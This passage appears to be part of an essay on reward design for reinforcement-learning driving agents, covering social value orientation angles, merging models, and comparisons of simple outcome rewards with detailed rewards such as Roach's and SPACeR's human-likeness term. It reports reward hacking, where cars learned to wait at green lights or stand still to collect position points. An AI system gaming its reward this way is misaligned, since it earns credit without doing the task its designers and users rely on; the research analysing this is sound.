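It is also doubtful that the angle measures a stable trait. In one recorded merge, the driver in the main lane looked egoistic after 2 seconds, more prosocial after 5, when their car dropped back, and egoistic again once the other car had merged. An angle that changes this quickly may only reflect what the car is doing at that moment. Reliable estimates also come late. In a simulated merge with a true angle of 80°, the estimate was poor until the cars began to interact strongly, and it drifted away from the true value again afterwards. An earlier estimate would be more useful to a planner that has to predict whether the other driver will yield.

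Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2024), in *A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers' behavior*, reject the assumption that merging drivers are rational maximisers who don't communicate. In their model, a driver keeps to a plan until the perceived risk of a collision exceeds a personal threshold, and infers the other driver's intentions from how the car moves. The model reproduced which driver went first, the gaps between the cars and the pattern of acceleration in an experiment with nine pairs of people. If the model is right, the driver who "became prosocial" may only have perceived a higher risk of collision. The experiment was very simple, with no steering and no right of way, and the researchers fitted the thresholds to the same drivers whose behaviour the model reproduced.

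This criticism applies to SVO as a theory of people. A designer can still use the SVO angle to set an automated car's own reward. *Learning-based social coordination to improve safety and robustness of cooperative autonomous vehicles* (2022) does this, on the grounds that human drivers' angles are unknown.

With more than two cars, the designer also has to decide whose outcomes count. *Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles with Interaction-Aware Behavioral Prediction and Social-Attention Neural Network* (2023) averages the rewards of the neighbouring cars. If four bystanders join the merge above, the average gain from yielding falls from 4 points to 0.8, so under the same formula the driver yields only above 51°. A prosocial driver at 45° would keep the merging car out just because more cars were nearby.

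### The case for simple outcome rewards

Jaeger and colleagues argue that a reward should specify what the car has to achieve and leave out how. Their reward at each step is

$$r_t = \mathrm{RC}_t \prod p_t - T$$

RC is the percentage of the route completed in that step. The factors p lie between 0 and 1 and reduce the reward while the car is, for example, speeding. A collision or a red-light violation ends the episode and also subtracts T = 1 point. The car can collect at most 100 points, so it cannot exploit the reward by collecting points indefinitely.

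They compared this with the reward from Roach, an earlier CARLA driver, which adds up terms for speed, position and orientation, using hand-written rules to calculate the desired value of each. Under that reward, the car sometimes learned to wait at green lights. It earned points for standing still at a red light, and lights in CARLA are often red for a long time, so waiting for the next red light was easier than driving on.

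The table shows driving scores out of 100, averaged over five training runs. The batch is the amount of data used for each update of the network.

| Batch size | Roach reward | Simple reward |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 34 | 21 |
| 1,024 | 2 | 38 |

With the larger batch and the Roach reward, the car stood still on many routes because its position and orientation were already good. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that larger batches reduce the randomness that would otherwise help training escape such local optima. Large batches matter because they let many computers collect data in parallel. The car trained with the simple reward on 300 million samples scored 64.

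The simple reward does very badly on the indifference test. If a crash happens at the start, completing the route earns 100 points and crashing loses 1, so driving has a higher expected reward than staying put as long as the car crashes on fewer than 100 of every 101 trips. The car still has a reason to be careful, because crashing forfeits the reward for the rest of the route. If a gap in traffic will eventually appear, the car gains little by taking a risk instead of waiting.

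An opponent can take that option away. Suppose the car is halfway along its route and another car will block the junction forever. Waiting earns no more points, while forcing a way through earns 50 if it works. Ignoring discounting, the reward then favours forcing a way through whenever the crash risk is below 98%. Jaeger and colleagues tested their car in simulated and recorded traffic, not against opponents trained to obstruct it.

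### The case for detailed rewards

The comparison also gives a reason to use the detailed reward, which was clearly better at the smaller batch size. Hints about speed and position make up for a shortage of data. In the drone races, by contrast, dense rewards failed where the course required a detour.

A better argument for a detailed reward is that some good driving doesn't benefit the driver. Sisask and colleagues' cars often drove past pedestrians who were waiting to cross, and more training on the same reward would not fix this. The reward has to account for other people's interests, through a traffic rule, a weight such as the SVO angle, or a penalty for making others brake. In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) sort driving objectives into safety, comfort, progress and traffic rules, and criticize how existing rewards combine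 them.

Sisask and colleagues' own reward shows how a designer can include many terms without creating the Roach problem. A car gets 0.25 points for each waypoint it reaches. There are also small rewards for keeping to the centre and direction of the lane. Even with the highest weights, a car parked perfectly in its lane for a full 40-second episode would collect only about 0.11 points from them, less than half the value of one waypoint. Under the Roach reward, a stationary car could do well. The number of terms therefore seems to matter less than whether a car can live off them without going anywhere. (Small terms don't prevent every exploit, as the cars that drove around the red-light line showed.)

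### Taking part of the reward from people

Instead of writing down every detail of good driving, a designer can score a car by how closely it resembles human drivers. *SPACeR* adds such a score to self-play:

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{task}} + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here π_ref is the probability that a model of human traffic assigns to the car's action. Before weighting by α, the penalty is 0.69 points for an action with a probability of 50% and 4.6 points for one with a probability of 1%. The car gets this feedback at every step, so it doesn't have to work out which of its actions, or which other car, caused a collision several seconds later.

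*SPACeR* also adds a KL penalty, but in the opposite direction from Cornelisse and colleagues'. Suppose people yield at a certain merge 80% of the time. A policy that always yields gets a penalty of only 0.22 under *SPACeR*, but an infinite one under the other version, because it never does what people do 20% of the time. *SPACeR* therefore lets a car settle on one common human behaviour, while Cornelisse and colleagues' penalty pushes it to keep the full range.

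*SPACeR* scored 0.741 on a Waymo realism benchmark, compared with 0.710 for self-play without human guidance and 0.766 for the imitation model that served as its reference. Removing the reward for reaching a goal did not hurt its cars' performance. But the designers still set the collision penalty by hand, at 0.75. If reaching the goal earns 1 point, a car that crashes on four trips in seven still breaks even. It is hard to get a better figure from recordings of ordinary traffic, because they contain too few crashes to show how much risk people would accept to save time.

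*TerraZero* argues that regularising self-play with imitation stops cars from exploring beyond recorded behaviour. *SHRED* likewise trains without human demonstrations. A car that is free to explore may discover a safer response to a rare emergency, or it may learn a convention that no human driver would expect. To find out which happens more often, and so whether the freedom is worth having, researchers would have to test cars trained with and without imitation in the same unfamiliar traffic, including people.
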